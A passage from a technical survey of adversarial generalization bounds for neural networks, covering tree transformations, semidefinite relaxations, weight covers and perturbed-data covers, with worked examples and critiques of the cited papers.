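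The larger cover includes members that only make distinctions irrelevant to the robust loss. Let x = (1, 0, 0) with label +1, and compare the weight vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Both have margin 0 and robust margin −ε, so one representative could serve for both. But their outputs differ by √2·ε at some points of the ball, so a fine whole-ball cover has to separate them. Using the intermediate adversarial example doesn't avoid this problem. At the worst-case input for the first vector, (1, −ε, 0), the two outputs are −ε and 0, so the lemma bounds the difference between the robust margins by ε, although the true difference is 0.

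The two-part cover also works for cube perturbations. The dual norm can then be as large as M√d, which multiplies the number of grid points by √d and adds only ½·ln d to the logarithm of the cover's size. The √d factor in the complexity comes from the size of the penalty, not from the number of cover members.

For deep networks, which have no comparable formula, a proof may have to control the whole ball for lack of anything better.

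### Lower bounds for networks

A network can compute a linear function, so the linear lower bounds also apply to networks. Yin and colleagues' earlier lower bound for cube perturbations has the same two parts as the linear one.

Xiao and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_L. Let B now be the length of the inputs in the norm of the perturbations. For some activation function and some dataset, the robust complexity is at least a constant times

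(B + ε) · M₁M₂⋯M_L / √n

Their proof takes the identity as the activation. The first weight matrix has a vector w in its first row and zeros elsewhere, and every later matrix has a single nonzero entry, Mᵢ, in its top left corner. This network computes M_L⋯M₂·(w·x), a linear function whose weight vector can have any length up to the product of all the norms, so the linear lower bound applies. The proof also produces a factor of max(1, d^(1/2 − 1/p)), which the stated theorem omits. This factor is 1 for p ≤ 2 and √d for cube perturbations, which matches the result of Yin and colleagues.

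This construction uses one unit in each layer and no nonlinearity, so it can't show whether a robust bound must grow with width or depth. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that their upper and lower bounds differ in their dependence on both. For the ordinary loss, the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues gives a bound within a factor of about √L of the same expression with ε = 0, with no width factor. A width factor in a robust bound could therefore be a real effect of the adversary or only a weakness of the proof, and the lower bounds are consistent with either.

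### Networks with one hidden layer

A single ReLU unit is hardly more difficult to analyze than a linear classifier. Awasthi and colleagues bound its robust complexity by an ordinary linear complexity plus the same term εMD/(2√n). The linear complexity leaves out examples with label +1 whose inputs have length at most ε. The adversary can move such an input to zero, where the unit outputs 0 for every choice of weights, so these examples can't help the class fit noise.

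With several units, the adversary needs one perturbation that works against all of them together. Consider networks

f(x) = Σ uⱼ·φ(wⱼ·x)

with m hidden units, where the absolute output weights |uⱼ| add up to at most U and each wⱼ has ℓr norm at most M. The activation φ has Lipschitz constant ρ and φ(0) = 0. With B again the length of the inputs in the perturbation norm, Awasthi and colleagues prove

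R̃ ≤ ρUMD·(B + ε)/√n · (1 + √(d(m+1)·ln 36))

(A later passage of the paper has ln(9n) in place of ln 36.)

The first fraction resembles an ordinary bound. Without an adversary, one step of layer peeling gives 2ρUMB/√n when every norm is Euclidean. The last factor makes the bound large. It is roughly the square root of the number of weights, since the network has m(d+1) weights, which is close to d(m+1). For d = 3,072 and m = 100 it is about 1,055, so even if all the norms were 1, we would need more than a million training examples to bring the bound down to 1. Choosing a suitable norm for the weights makes D equal to 1 but does not remove this factor.

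Xiao and colleagues group this result with methods that solve for the worst-case input exactly. That description fits only part of the paper, because the formula for x* holds only for ReLU, while the bound above holds for every Lipschitz activation.

A second bound by Awasthi and colleagues does use the structure of x*. It requires 1 < p < ∞ and inputs of length at least ε. At the worst-case input, each ReLU unit receives a negative number, zero or a positive number. Two training examples belong to the same group if they produce the same pattern across all the units. Let Π be the largest number of groups that any network in the class produces, and C the number of groupings that the class can produce. The second bound replaces the factor 1 + √(d(m+1)·ln 36) with C·√Π.

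We would expect the square root of Π if each group behaved like a linear problem. A group with k examples would then contribute about √k to the sum over the training set, and Π groups that share n examples would together contribute at most √(Πn).

This removes the explicit dependence on d and m, but C·√Π may be much larger than the factor it replaces, because C enters directly rather than through a logarithm. In our own example, the sample contains 99 inputs that are orthogonal to each other and have length 10ε. A single ReLU unit can be active on any subset of them and inactive on the rest if its weight vector is the sum of the inputs in the subset minus the sum of the others, scaled to length 1. Its product with each input is then ±10ε/√99, which is just over ε in absolute value, so the adversary can't switch the unit on or off. One unit therefore gives 2^98 groupings.

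Awasthi and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, Π grows at most like m to a power of order 1/ε². There can never be more than n groups, and with n groups √Π cancels the 1/√n in the bound. For 10 hidden units and 50,000 examples, their estimate is smaller than n only if the power is below 4.7. They present the approach as a step towards dimension-free bounds and leave further study of these quantities open.

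### What a substitute loss can guarantee

Three substitute losses ĥ appear in this literature. Khim and Loh relax the maximum layer by layer, and Yin and colleagues relax it into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem. Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, replace the optimal adversary with an attack that takes one gradient step.

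| Substitute | Networks | Compared with the robust loss | What the bound limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree transformation | Any depth | Never smaller | Robust test loss |
| Semidefinite relaxation | One hidden layer, ReLU, cube perturbations | Never smaller | Robust test loss |
| One-step attack | Any depth | Never larger | Test loss under that attack |

Suppose first that ĥ is never smaller than h̃. The ordinary theorem applies to the class Ĥ of substitute losses, so with high probability

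robust test loss ≤ substitute test loss ≤ substitute training loss + 2R(Ĥ) + (a small term)

This is a valid guarantee against every attack in the perturbation set. To get a bound on the robust generalization gap, we subtract the robust training loss from both ends:

robust generalization gap ≤ (substitute training loss − robust training loss) + 2R(Ĥ) + (a small term)

The difference in brackets is the average slack of the substitute on the training data, and it does not shrink as n grows. For example, suppose the robust training loss is 0.05, the substitute training loss is 0.40, and the remaining terms sum to 0.10. Then the robust test loss is at most 0.50, so the bound on the gap between robust test and training loss is 0.45, of which 0.35 is slack.

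Xiao and colleagues correctly object that these bounds do not characterize the robust generalization gap, and that the substitute training loss differs from the loss that adversarial training minimizes in practice. But a user who wants to know how a network will perform under attack needs an upper bound on the robust test loss, and a substitute that is never smaller than the robust loss provides one. We can also estimate how far the substitute exceeds the robust loss on the training set, since any attack on that set gives a lower bound on the robust training loss.

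If ĥ is never larger than h̃, the first inequality in the guarantee is reversed, so the substitute test loss can be low even when the robust test loss is high. We would need to control the slack on new data, which we cannot determine from the training set.

### The tree transformation

Khim and Loh assume that the loss decreases in y·f(x) and that the activations are nondecreasing. Take an example with label +1, so that the adversary wants to make the output as small as possible, and write the last layer as

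f(x') = Σ uⱼ·φ(gⱼ(x'))

The minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima, so allowing the adversary a different x' for every term gives a lower bound on the output. Since φ is nondecreasing, a term with a positive weight uⱼ is smallest when gⱼ is smallest, and a term with a negative weight is smallest when gⱼ is largest. This moves the optimization past the last layer and inside φ.

Each gⱼ is again a weighted sum of activations, so we can repeat the step until we reach the first layer. There each unit computes a linear function w·x', whose smallest and largest values are w·x − ε‖w‖ and w·x + ε‖w‖. The signs of the weights along the path from that unit to the output determine which value we need.

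The result is a tree-shaped network in which every path has its own perturbation. Two hidden layers of two units each give four paths, and three hidden layers of 100 units each give a million. We do not have to list the paths, because only each unit's smallest and largest values matter, and we can compute these layer by layer.

We can see the slack on networks A and B from the tree-cover example. The input is (2, 2), the adversary can shift each coordinate by up to 1, and the output weights are (1, −1):

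- **Network A** computes x₁ − x₂. The transformation sets the first unit to its smallest value, 1, and the second to its largest, 3. The result is −2, which is the exact robust margin.
- **Network B** computes x₁ − x₁ = 0. The transformation again sets the first unit to 1 and the second to 3, although both units read the same coordinate. The result is −2, but the true robust margin is 0.

The substitute hinge loss is 3 for both networks, and the robust hinge loss is 3 for A and 1 for B. (One corollary in the paper prints an equals sign between the robust test loss and the substitute test loss. The proposition behind it gives only an inequality, and network B shows that the two can differ.)

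In return, the inner maximum is gone, and layer peeling works again because the transformed network depends on the training inputs x and not on x*. Let cᵢ be the largest row sum of absolute weights in layer i, F the Frobenius norm of the first weight matrix, and t the largest dual norm of any of its rows. For inputs of Euclidean length at most B, Khim and Loh bound the complexity of the transformed class by

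(F·B + t·ε) · c₂c₃⋯c_L · (√(2(L−1)·ln 2) + 1) / √n

The bound doesn't depend explicitly on width or dimension, and its depth factor is only 4.5 for ten layers. But the row sums can be large in wide layers. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix with entries ±1/32 and orthogonal rows has spectral norm 1, but every row sum is 32, so nine such layers multiply the bound by about 35 trillion. Large row sums can also increase the slack, because each layer may widen the range between a unit's smallest and largest values by a factor of up to cᵢ.

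A second version of the bound takes the ordinary training loss and adds ε·t·c₂⋯c_L times the average slope of the loss at the transformed outputs. The product t·c₂⋯c_L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so this added term is also similar to Λε. With the cross-entropy loss, the slope is small on examples that the transformed network classifies confidently and correctly, which makes the added term smaller.

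### The semidefinite relaxation

Yin and colleagues study cube perturbations of the input to ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They build on a certificate from Raghunathan and colleagues that bounds how much any perturbation can lower the network's margin. A cube perturbation moves each input coordinate by at most ε, so it changes an output by at most ε times the largest possible sum of absolute slopes. The slopes depend on which hidden units are active, so finding the largest sum would require searching over all patterns of active units and all signs of the slopes. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the width and the dimension.

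The relaxation replaces each combination, a list of numbers ±1, with a matrix P. If P came from a combination, its entries would be the products of all pairs of these numbers. The relaxed problem requires only that P be positive semidefinite with diagonal entries at most 1, which makes it convex and solvable in polynomial time. It allows all the matrices that come from combinations, as well as others, so its maximum is at least as large as the original.

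The substitute loss is the ramp loss of the ordinary margin minus a penalty εS, where S comes from the relaxed problem. The important feature for the proof is that S depends on the weights but not on the input. As in the linear case, the penalty is the same for every training example, so in the Rademacher complexity it multiplies only the sum of the random signs. The rest of the expression contains the ordinary margins at the unperturbed inputs, to which Bartlett and colleagues' covering bound applies directly. For ramp width γ, the adversary contributes an additional term

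2εb₁b₂ / (γ√n)

where b₁ is the entrywise 1-norm of the first weight matrix and b₂ the (2,1)-norm of the second. The dimension does not appear explicitly, although b₁ can grow with it.

A penalty that ignores the input also makes the substitute loose, because it must be large enough for the worst input. Suppose a network's margin is ReLU(t) and ε = 0.1. At t = 10 the adversary can lower the margin by 0.1, so the penalty must be at least 0.1. At t = −10 the unit is inactive throughout the perturbation set, so the adversary can't change the margin, but the penalty is still at least 0.1.

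Neither relaxation is better in every case. Both papers describe their bounds as not directly comparable, because they rest on different ideas and norms. The tree transformation accounts for the input and works at any depth, while the semidefinite penalty treats the hidden units jointly.

### The one-step attack

Gao and Wang's substitute is the loss at the point that the fast gradient sign method finds. This attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that increases the loss:

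x̂ = x + ε·sign(∇h(x))

For a linear classifier with cube perturbations and a loss that strictly decreases in the margin, x̂ is the worst-case input, so the substitute loss equals the robust loss. For other functions, x̂ is still in the perturbation set but may not be the worst case, so its loss is at most the robust loss and may be far below it.

The substitute loss can be lower than even the ordinary loss, as the triangular bump g from the earlier example shows. The bump has its peak of 1 at t = 0.05. Take the training input 0.01 with label 0, the loss |g|, and ε = 0.1. The ordinary loss is 0.2 and the robust loss is 1. The gradient points to the right, so the attack moves the input past the peak to 0.11, where the loss is 0.

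Xiao and colleagues report that Gao and Wang also assume a lower bound κ on the size of the gradient at every input, and that κ appears in the denominator of their bound. A Euclidean version of the attack, which moves the input by ε·∇h/‖∇h‖, shows why this condition helps. If two networks have nearly equal gradients of length at least κ, their directions differ by at most 1/κ times the difference between the gradients. The attacked inputs are then close together too, and the proof can compare the networks there. Without the lower bound, the gradient could be close to zero, where a tiny change in the weights can reverse the direction of the attack.

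Xiao and colleagues call the condition strong, and it seems impossible to satisfy for a norm-bounded class. Every norm ball of weights contains the all-zero network, whose output is constant and whose gradient is therefore zero everywhere. Even for a single trained network, the hinge loss is flat wherever the margin exceeds 1, and training pushes examples toward such margins. The condition also rules out a smooth loss with a peak inside the perturbation set, since the gradient is zero at the peak.

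When the condition holds, the result bounds the test loss under the fast gradient sign method. This is useful if the adversary uses that method, but a stronger attack can find inputs with a higher loss, and the bound does not apply to those inputs.

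## Covering the weights or covering the perturbations

For deep networks we have no exact formula for the robust loss, and a substitute loss leads to a bound on a different quantity. Two methods bound the complexity of the robust loss itself. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao and colleagues cover the weight matrices instead of their products with the inputs, so a representative stays accurate wherever the adversary moves the input. In *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022) keep the ordinary covers but add perturbed copies of every example to the training data. Covering the weights adds a factor to the bound that grows with network size, while the perturbed copies add one that grows with the input dimension.

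### Replacing the layers one at a time

Take a ReLU network whose weight matrices W₁, …, W_L have Frobenius norms at most M₁, …, M_L. Suppose the inputs have Euclidean length at most B, the adversary can move each input by up to ε, and the loss changes no faster than the network's output.

For each layer we make a finite list of matrices, chosen without using the training data, such that every permitted Wⱼ lies within Frobenius distance δⱼ of some matrix on the list. We form a network's representative by replacing each Wⱼ with the nearest matrix on that layer's list, Cⱼ. If the lists have N₁, …, N_L members, there are N₁N₂⋯N_L representatives. The log of this number is the sum of the logs of the list sizes, as in the tree construction, but here no list depends on another.

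By the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples, we can compare the robust losses of a network and its representative on one training example by comparing their outputs at a single point x̄ of the perturbation set. This point depends on both networks. That dependence was a problem for matrix covering, but it isn't one here, because networks whose weight matrices are close give similar outputs at every input.

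To bound the difference at x̄, we turn the network into its representative by replacing W₁ with C₁, then W₂ with C₂, and so on. Layer j receives the same input just before and just after its own replacement, since the layers below it have already changed. That input has length at most (B + ε)M₁⋯Mⱼ₋₁. The output of layer j changes by at most δⱼ times this length, and the later layers amplify the change by at most Mⱼ₊₁⋯M_L. With P = (B + ε)M₁M₂⋯M_L, the replacement changes the network's output by at most Pδⱼ/Mⱼ. Adding up the L replacements gives

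difference of the robust losses ≤ P·(δ₁/M₁ + δ₂/M₂ + ⋯ + δ_L/M_L)

This sum is called telescoping because the outputs of all the networks between the first and the last cancel. For example, suppose a network has two layers with one unit each and weights 2 and 3, and its representative has weights 2.1 and 2.9. At x̄ = 1, changing the weights one at a time moves the output from 6 to 6.3 and then to 6.09. The two steps have sizes 0.3 and 0.21, so the sum bounds the difference by 0.51. The true difference is 0.09, because the two errors partly cancel.

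### Where the width factor comes from

To keep the total error below ζ, we can give every layer an equal share by setting δⱼ = Mⱼζ/(LP). The remaining task is to count the matrices on each list. An m × m matrix is a point in m² dimensions, so the standard volume estimate gives a list with at most

(3Mⱼ/δⱼ)^(m²) = (3LP/ζ)^(m²)

members. If no layer has more than m inputs or outputs, the cover of the robust losses satisfies

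ln N(H̃, ζ) ≤ L·m²·ln(3LP/ζ)

Dudley's integral only has to run up to ζ = P, because no network's output exceeds P and so the all-zero network can represent every other at that resolution. The average of ln(1/t) for t between 0 and 1 is 1, so the integral of the square root of the log-size is at most P·m·√(L(1 + ln 3L)). The result is

R(H̃) ≤ 12·(B + ε)·m·√(L(1 + ln 3L))·M₁M₂⋯M_L / √n

Xiao and colleagues state the bound with slightly different constants and give its order as (B + ε)·m·√(L ln L)·∏Mⱼ/√n. They count the input dimension among the widths, so here m is at least d.

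The factor m is the square root of m², the number of weights in a layer. It has little to do with the adversary, since the same proof gives the same factor when ε = 0. For the ordinary loss, however, the peeling argument of Golowich and colleagues avoids this factor and gives B·√L·∏Mⱼ/√n. The robust bound is larger by a factor of about m·√(ln L), and the adversary contributes only the change from B to B + ε. Better counting would not remove the factor m, because any cover of the Frobenius ball at distance δⱼ needs at least (Mⱼ/δⱼ)^(m²) members. But the telescoping argument only requires Wⱼ − Cⱼ to scale the lengths of the vectors it multiplies by at most δⱼ. This is a weaker condition than closeness in the Frobenius norm, so smaller covers may be enough.

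For linear classifiers the √d factor is unnecessary, as it was with the whole-ball cover. With one layer and one output, the bound is of order √d·(B + ε)M/√n, whereas the exact solution for Euclidean perturbations has no √d. Xiao and colleagues write that their approach recovers the known linear bounds, but with the volume cover it does so only in one dimension.

For two-layer networks, they call their bound strictly tighter than that of Awasthi and colleagues because it lacks a factor of √(ln n). But the main version of Awasthi and colleagues' bound has the constant ln 36 there instead, and the two bounds are then of the same order.

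If B and ε are measured in the ℓp norm with p > 2, the bound gains a factor of d^(1/2 − 1/p), which converts lengths in that norm to Euclidean lengths. For p = ∞, where the perturbation set is a cube, this factor is √d. A second theorem avoids the conversion by limiting the largest row sum of absolute weights in each layer and covering the matrices row by row. For several classes with a ramp loss of width γ, the bound gains a factor of 2/γ. The bound depends on the number of classes through the size of the last layer and its norm limit.

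### Spectral norms cost nothing extra

The proof uses the Frobenius norm only to say that Wx is at most ‖W‖ times as long as x. The spectral norm has the same property. The volume estimate also works in every norm, by a lemma that Mustafa and colleagues quote from earlier work. We can therefore measure the weights and the distances between them in the spectral norm throughout. The result, which is our own variation on the theorem, is a bound of order

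(B + ε)·m·√(L ln L)·s₁s₂⋯s_L / √n

where sⱼ limits the spectral norm of layer j. It is never worse than the Frobenius version, and in the earlier example of ten layers with 100 singular values each, the product of norms falls from 10 billion to 1.

This also affects how the result compares with the ordinary bound of Bartlett and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues describe the two bounds as having a comparable dependence on width and depth, since the corresponding factor in the ordinary bound lies between L^(3/2) and L^(3/2)·m. But this leaves out the products of norms, which are Frobenius norms in one bound and spectral norms in the other. With spectral norms in both, the comparison is fair, and either bound can be smaller. If every layer is the identity, each ratio of the (2,1)-norm to the spectral norm is m, so the ordinary bound has the factor L^(3/2)·m and the weight cover gives a bound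 smaller by a factor of roughly L. If the ratios are close to 1, the ordinary bound has no width factor.

### Was this the first bound for deep networks?

Xiao and colleagues present their theorem as the first bound on the robust Rademacher complexity of deep networks. Mustafa and colleagues make a similar claim for the first bounds that apply to the robust loss of deep networks directly, though they cite a version of Xiao and colleagues' paper dated 2021. (They attribute to that version a factor of K√K for K classes. The published version has no such explicit factor.)

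Most of the ingredients are older. Tu and colleagues covered the weights of deep networks in 2018, with the same volume estimate and a layer-by-layer inequality equivalent to the telescoping sum. They needed covers that are accurate at every input because they let the whole data distribution move. Their bound on the robust test loss contains the term

(288/(γ√n)) · B·m·s₁⋯s_L · (Σ √(Mᵢ/sᵢ))²

with the same factor m and, already, a product of spectral norms. They suspected that the dependence on dimension came from using covering numbers, and hoped that working with the Rademacher complexity directly might avoid it.

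They did not bound the robust generalization gap, because their result compares the robust test loss with the ordinary training loss plus a term of up to Λε. Such a bound needed only one more step, since a cover that is accurate at every input also covers the robust losses. If we put their covering estimate into Dudley's integral for H̃, we get a bound on R(H̃) of the same form, with 72 in place of 288 and B + ε in place of B. So the priority claim holds for the quantity that Xiao and colleagues bound, but the weight cover was not new to the adversarial setting.

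### Noise instead of a cover

PAC-Bayes bounds use the same inequality without a list of representatives. We add random noise to the trained weights, and the bound includes a penalty for how far the resulting distribution lies from one chosen before training. More noise reduces the penalty, but too much changes the loss, so we use the telescoping sum to work out how much is safe. For the robust loss, we can apply the sum at the intermediate adversarial example, which again replaces B with B + ε.

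Xiao and colleagues credit the ordinary version to Neyshabur and colleagues (2018). They credit adversarial versions to *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) and to a 2023 paper by Xiao, Sun and Luo. According to Mustafa and colleagues, the bounds of Farnia, Zhang and Tse assume that the learner knows the attack in advance, which is a strong assumption because an adversary can choose any attack.

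### Counting each function only once

Many different weights compute the same function, so a cover of the weights contains duplicates. A ReLU unit with incoming weight 2 and outgoing weight 3 computes 3·ReLU(2t), which equals 6·ReLU(t), so the weights 1 and 6 would do as well. Reordering the units of a layer, together with their weights, also leaves the function unchanged. Deng and colleagues remove both kinds of duplicates and obtain covers that are accurate at every input, with

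N ≤ (1/G)·(C/ζ)^(S − H)

members. Here S is the number of weights and biases, H is the number of hidden units, G is the number of ways to reorder the units within their layers, and C depends on the architecture and on the largest permitted weight. Rescaling removes one dimension for each hidden unit, because we can fix one weight at each unit and rescale the others. The result covers convolutional and residual networks too, with channels in place of units (in residual blocks, only the inner channels count). It also allows bias terms, which many norm-based bounds exclude.

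For a loss that changes no faster than the output, the same list covers the robust losses at the same resolution.

Dudley's integral depends on the covering number only through its logarithm, so the two savings matter little when the input has many coordinates. For one hidden layer of 128 units, G is about 3.86 × 10²¹⁵, and at ζ = 0.01 the smaller exponent removes another factor of 10²⁵⁶. Together these reduce the logarithm by about 1,090. With a single input coordinate, the network has 385 weights and biases, so the factor ζ^(−S) has logarithm 1,773 and the savings are substantial. With 3,072 input coordinates, as for CIFAR-10 images, that logarithm is about 1.8 million, and the savings are 0.06% of it. Deng and colleagues describe both reductions as lower-order corrections in wide networks.

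They also prove that the exponent S − H is the best possible. Covers that are accurate at every input must therefore grow with the number of weights at fine resolutions, and further use of symmetry cannot change this. The lower bound applies to uniform covers of the networks, not to covers of the robust losses, which can be quite different, as linear classifiers show.

### Adding perturbed copies to the data

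The enlarged-data method of Mustafa and colleagues covers the perturbations instead of the weights. We choose a finite set of perturbations such that every permitted perturbation is close to one of them. For each training input, we then add a copy perturbed by each member of this set, with the original label. The enlarged data set depends on the training inputs and ε but not on any network, so the inputs are fixed again, and both matrix covering and the tree construction work on them.

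Suppose that every loss h has Lipschitz constant Λ in the input, and that every permitted shift is within ζ/(2Λ) of a chosen one. A cover for the robust losses then takes two steps:

- **Replace the ball with the copies.** The largest loss over the copies of x is at most ζ/2 below the largest loss over the whole perturbation set, because some copy lies within ζ/(2Λ) of the worst-case input.
- **Cover the ordinary losses on the copies.** If a representative is within ζ/2 of h at every copy of x, their largest losses over the copies also differ by at most ζ/2.

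The total error is at most ζ. For example, the triangular bump g is 0 at the training input x = 0 and rises to 1 at t = 0.05. Its slope is 20, so for ζ = 0.5 every shift has to be within 0.0125 of a copy. Eight copies, spaced 0.025 apart, are enough to cover the interval from −0.1 to 0.1. The bump has height 0.75 at the copies at 0.0375 and 0.0625, so the copies capture most of the robust loss that the training input alone misses.

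The second step needs accuracy at every copy, so Mustafa and colleagues measure distance by the largest difference over the enlarged data rather than the root mean square. An average over a huge number of copies would hide a large error at the one copy the adversary picks.

Covers of this kind exist at a moderate price. To see why, take a linear function whose absolute weights sum to at most a, on inputs whose coordinates have absolute value at most b. As in the proof of Maurey's lemma, we replace the weights with an average of k randomly drawn corner points. Each draw gives an output between −ab and ab, so by Hoeffding's inequality the average is wrong by more than ζ at a given input with probability at most 2·exp(−kζ²/(2a²b²)). With N inputs, the chance of a large error at any of them is at most N times as big. It is below 1 as soon as

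k > 2a²b²·ln(2N)/ζ²

so a suitable choice of k corner points exists. The cover has log-size k·ln(2d), and the number of inputs enters only through ln(2N). Mustafa and colleagues use similar results for Euclidean norms and for deep networks, which have the same logarithmic dependence.

With two candidates per example, using separate trees for every combination adds n·ln 2 to the log-size. Using one cover that is accurate on both candidates only replaces ln(2n) with ln(4n).

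### The cost in dimension and depth

This cover requires too many copies of each example. To put every shift within a tenth of the radius of one in the cover, the standard estimate uses (3·10)^d shifts. For d = 3,072, this number has 4,538 digits. Its natural logarithm is about 10,400, and the square root of that logarithm, about 102, enters the bound. Without an adversary, the same kind of cover on 50,000 examples gives a factor of √(ln 50,000), or about 3.3, so the copies make the bound about 31 times larger. A tighter estimate would not help much, because comparing volumes shows that at least 10^d shifts are necessary, and the square root of the logarithm would still be about 84.

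In return, the Lipschitz constant matters much less than in the simple Lipschitz argument, because the copies move closer together as ζ shrinks. Each example has at most (6Λε/ζ)^d copies. If Λ becomes 2,000 times larger, the factor of 102 rises only to about 184.

For cube perturbations of deep networks, inputs of Euclidean length at most B and a ramp loss of width γ, the robust generalization gap is at most of order

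L·(B + ε√d)/(γ√n) · s₁⋯s_L · √(Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)²) · √(d·ln(Λεn) + ln(mn)) · ln n

plus terms that don't depend on the network. (We have simplified the contents of the logarithms.) Here aᵢ limits the (2,1)-norm of layer i, except in the last layer, where it limits the Frobenius norm. The theorem's list of assumptions prints a different norm for the other layers, but the lemma behind it uses the (2,1)-norm.

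The dimension appears twice. The term ε√d comes from the shape of the cube and becomes ε for a Euclidean ball. The other √d comes from the number of copies and remains for both shapes. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that this factor is again unnecessary for linear classifiers.

The width m and the number of classes appear explicitly only inside a logarithm, although the (2,1)-norms can grow with the width. This is the main advantage over the weight cover. A first layer with 3,072 inputs and 1,000 units has 3,072,000 weights, the square root of which is about 1,753.

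Depth enters the factor L·√(Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)²) in two ways, through L and through the number of terms in the sum. The factor is at least of order L^(3/2) when the (2,1)-norm limits every layer, and it is never smaller than the corresponding factor in Bartlett and colleagues' bound, (Σ (aᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2). The two are equal when all the ratios aᵢ/sᵢ are the same. Otherwise the first is larger because it gives each layer an equal share of the error instead of the optimal share. This dependence on depth comes from the covering lemma, not from the adversary.

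The other effect does come from the adversary. Λ contains the product of the spectral norms, so adding layers that amplify their inputs requires more closely spaced copies. Each layer with spectral norm 2 doubles Λ and adds d·ln 2, or about 2,130 for CIFAR-10 images, to the logarithm of the number of copies.

### Small perturbation sets

The size of the cover depends on the dimension of the perturbation set, which may be much smaller than d. Mustafa and colleagues apply their method to an adversary that rotates or shears an image, a transformation described by four numbers. We need at most 30⁴ = 810,000 transformed copies of each image to ensure that every choice of these numbers is within a tenth of their range from one we have included. The square root of the logarithm of this count is about 3.7, instead of 102. The number of pixels then appears only inside a logarithm.

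(The proof assumes that a transformation makes an image at most four times as long in the Euclidean norm. This is reasonable for rotations, but the allowed transformations also include magnification. By our calculation, magnifying a single bright pixel tenfold makes a 32 × 32 image about 6.7 times as long.)

They describe this as the first bound for an attack that doesn't simply add a small vector to the input. The weight cover would also work here, because its proof assumes only that the perturbation set contains a worst-case input and that the perturbed inputs have limited length.

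If the adversary has only k choices for each example, we can add all of them to the data and skip the discretization. The enlarged set has kn points, and we need no Lipschitz condition. Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2019) study this case in *Improved generalization bounds for robust learning* and bound the generalization gap using the VC dimension.

A short calculation of our own shows how mild the cost can be. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension v labels the kn copies in at most (ekn/v)^v ways, and these labels determine the robust losses. Massart's lemma then gives

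R(H̃) ≤ √(2v·ln(ekn/v)/n)

For v = 100 and n = 50,000, the bound is 0.17 without an adversary and 0.24 with a thousand perturbations per example. The same counting argument explains why the construction of Montasser and colleagues needs so many special points. A class of VC dimension 1 can label the km perturbed copies of m examples in at most km + 1 ways, so its robust losses can take all 2^m patterns on those examples only if k is at least (2^m − 1)/m.

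Mustafa and colleagues object that in practically all real attacks, the adversary chooses from infinitely many perturbations. A finite set can replace a ball only if we control how the loss varies between the set's points, which again requires the Lipschitz condition and the exponential number of copies.

### Faster rates for smooth losses

All the bounds so far shrink like 1/√n. Mustafa and colleagues also prove a bound that shrinks like 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, when the robust training loss is zero and the loss function is smooth.

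Smoothness helps because a smooth loss that is never negative must be nearly flat where it is close to zero. Take the squared loss as an example. For positive numbers s and t,

|s² − t²| = (s + t)·|s − t| ≤ 2·√(max(s², t²))·|s − t|

so two networks with small losses have much closer losses than outputs. If we look only at networks with small training loss, we therefore have a smaller class to cover. The proof needs the same inequality for the robust loss. Mustafa and colleagues verify it for a smooth version of the ramp loss, but it also follows in general from the intermediate adversarial example. At x̄, the larger of the two ordinary losses equals the larger of the two robust losses, so the ordinary inequality at x̄ gives the robust one.

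Their theorem has roughly the form

robust test loss ≤ robust training loss + 106r + (a term of order √(r × robust training loss))

where r shrinks like 1/n and contains the log-size of the cover, with its factor of d. Terms of order 1/n that do not depend on the network come on top of this. When the training loss is not zero, the square root brings back the usual rate of 1/√n.

The constants are a problem in practice. For the smooth ramp loss with γ = 1, the part of 106r that doesn't depend on the network is about 5.2 million divided by n. With 50,000 examples this is 104, but the loss never exceeds 1. More generally, if a slow bound has the form √(K/n), the matching fast bound is about K/n, which is smaller only when K is less than n. A fast rate therefore improves bounds that are already informative, but can't fix one that is too large because of the dimension.

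## Covers that hold for every perturbed input at once

Covering the weights adds a factor of m to the robust bound, and enlarging the data set adds a factor of √d. Covers from Maurey's lemma avoid both factors, since their log-size grows only with ln(dm), but the ordinary proof builds each cover for one fixed input matrix. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al., COLT 2024) applies Maurey's lemma to all perturbed inputs at once. It gets a bound of the same form as Bartlett and colleagues' first bound for the ordinary loss, but its proof has a gap because it chooses the inputs and the representatives in the wrong order. The same list of matrices can close the gap, with an extra constant factor.

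### One list of matrices for a whole family of inputs

Let 𝒳 be a family of input matrices. A finite list of weight matrices is a uniform cover at resolution ζ if, for every X in 𝒳 and every permitted W, the list contains some W' with

‖WX − W'X‖ ≤ ζ

The uniform covering number is the length of the shortest such list. If 𝒳 has only one member, this is the ordinary matrix covering number.

Maurey's lemma already provides such a list. In the first version of Bartlett and colleagues' proof, the list of sparse matrices W' is the same for every X, and only the choice from it depends on X. So if every X in 𝒳 has norm at most b, one list serves the whole family, and the uniform covering number N satisfies

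ln N ≤ ⌈a²b²/ζ²⌉ · ln(2dm)

Here a again limits the entrywise 1-norm of W. The size of the family doesn't appear, so 𝒳 may be infinite.

### The inputs that can reach each layer

For a deep network, we need one such family for each layer. The first family, 𝒳₁, contains every matrix that the adversary can produce by moving each training input within its perturbation set. Each later family 𝒳ᵢ₊₁ contains φᵢ(WX) for every X in 𝒳ᵢ and every permitted W. For example, if the only training input is 2, ε = 1, and the first layer is a single ReLU unit with a weight between −2 and 2, then the first layer receives numbers between 1 and 3, and the second receives numbers between 0 and 6.

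The worst-case input still depends on the weights of all layers, including the later ones. But wherever the adversary moves the training inputs, the features that enter layer i form a member of 𝒳ᵢ, and the list for that layer covers the whole family. If every perturbed input has length at most B̃, the members of 𝒳ᵢ have norm at most

bᵢ = √n · B̃ · ρ₁s₁⋯ρᵢ₋₁sᵢ₋₁

where sᵢ again limits the spectral norm of layer i and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its activation.

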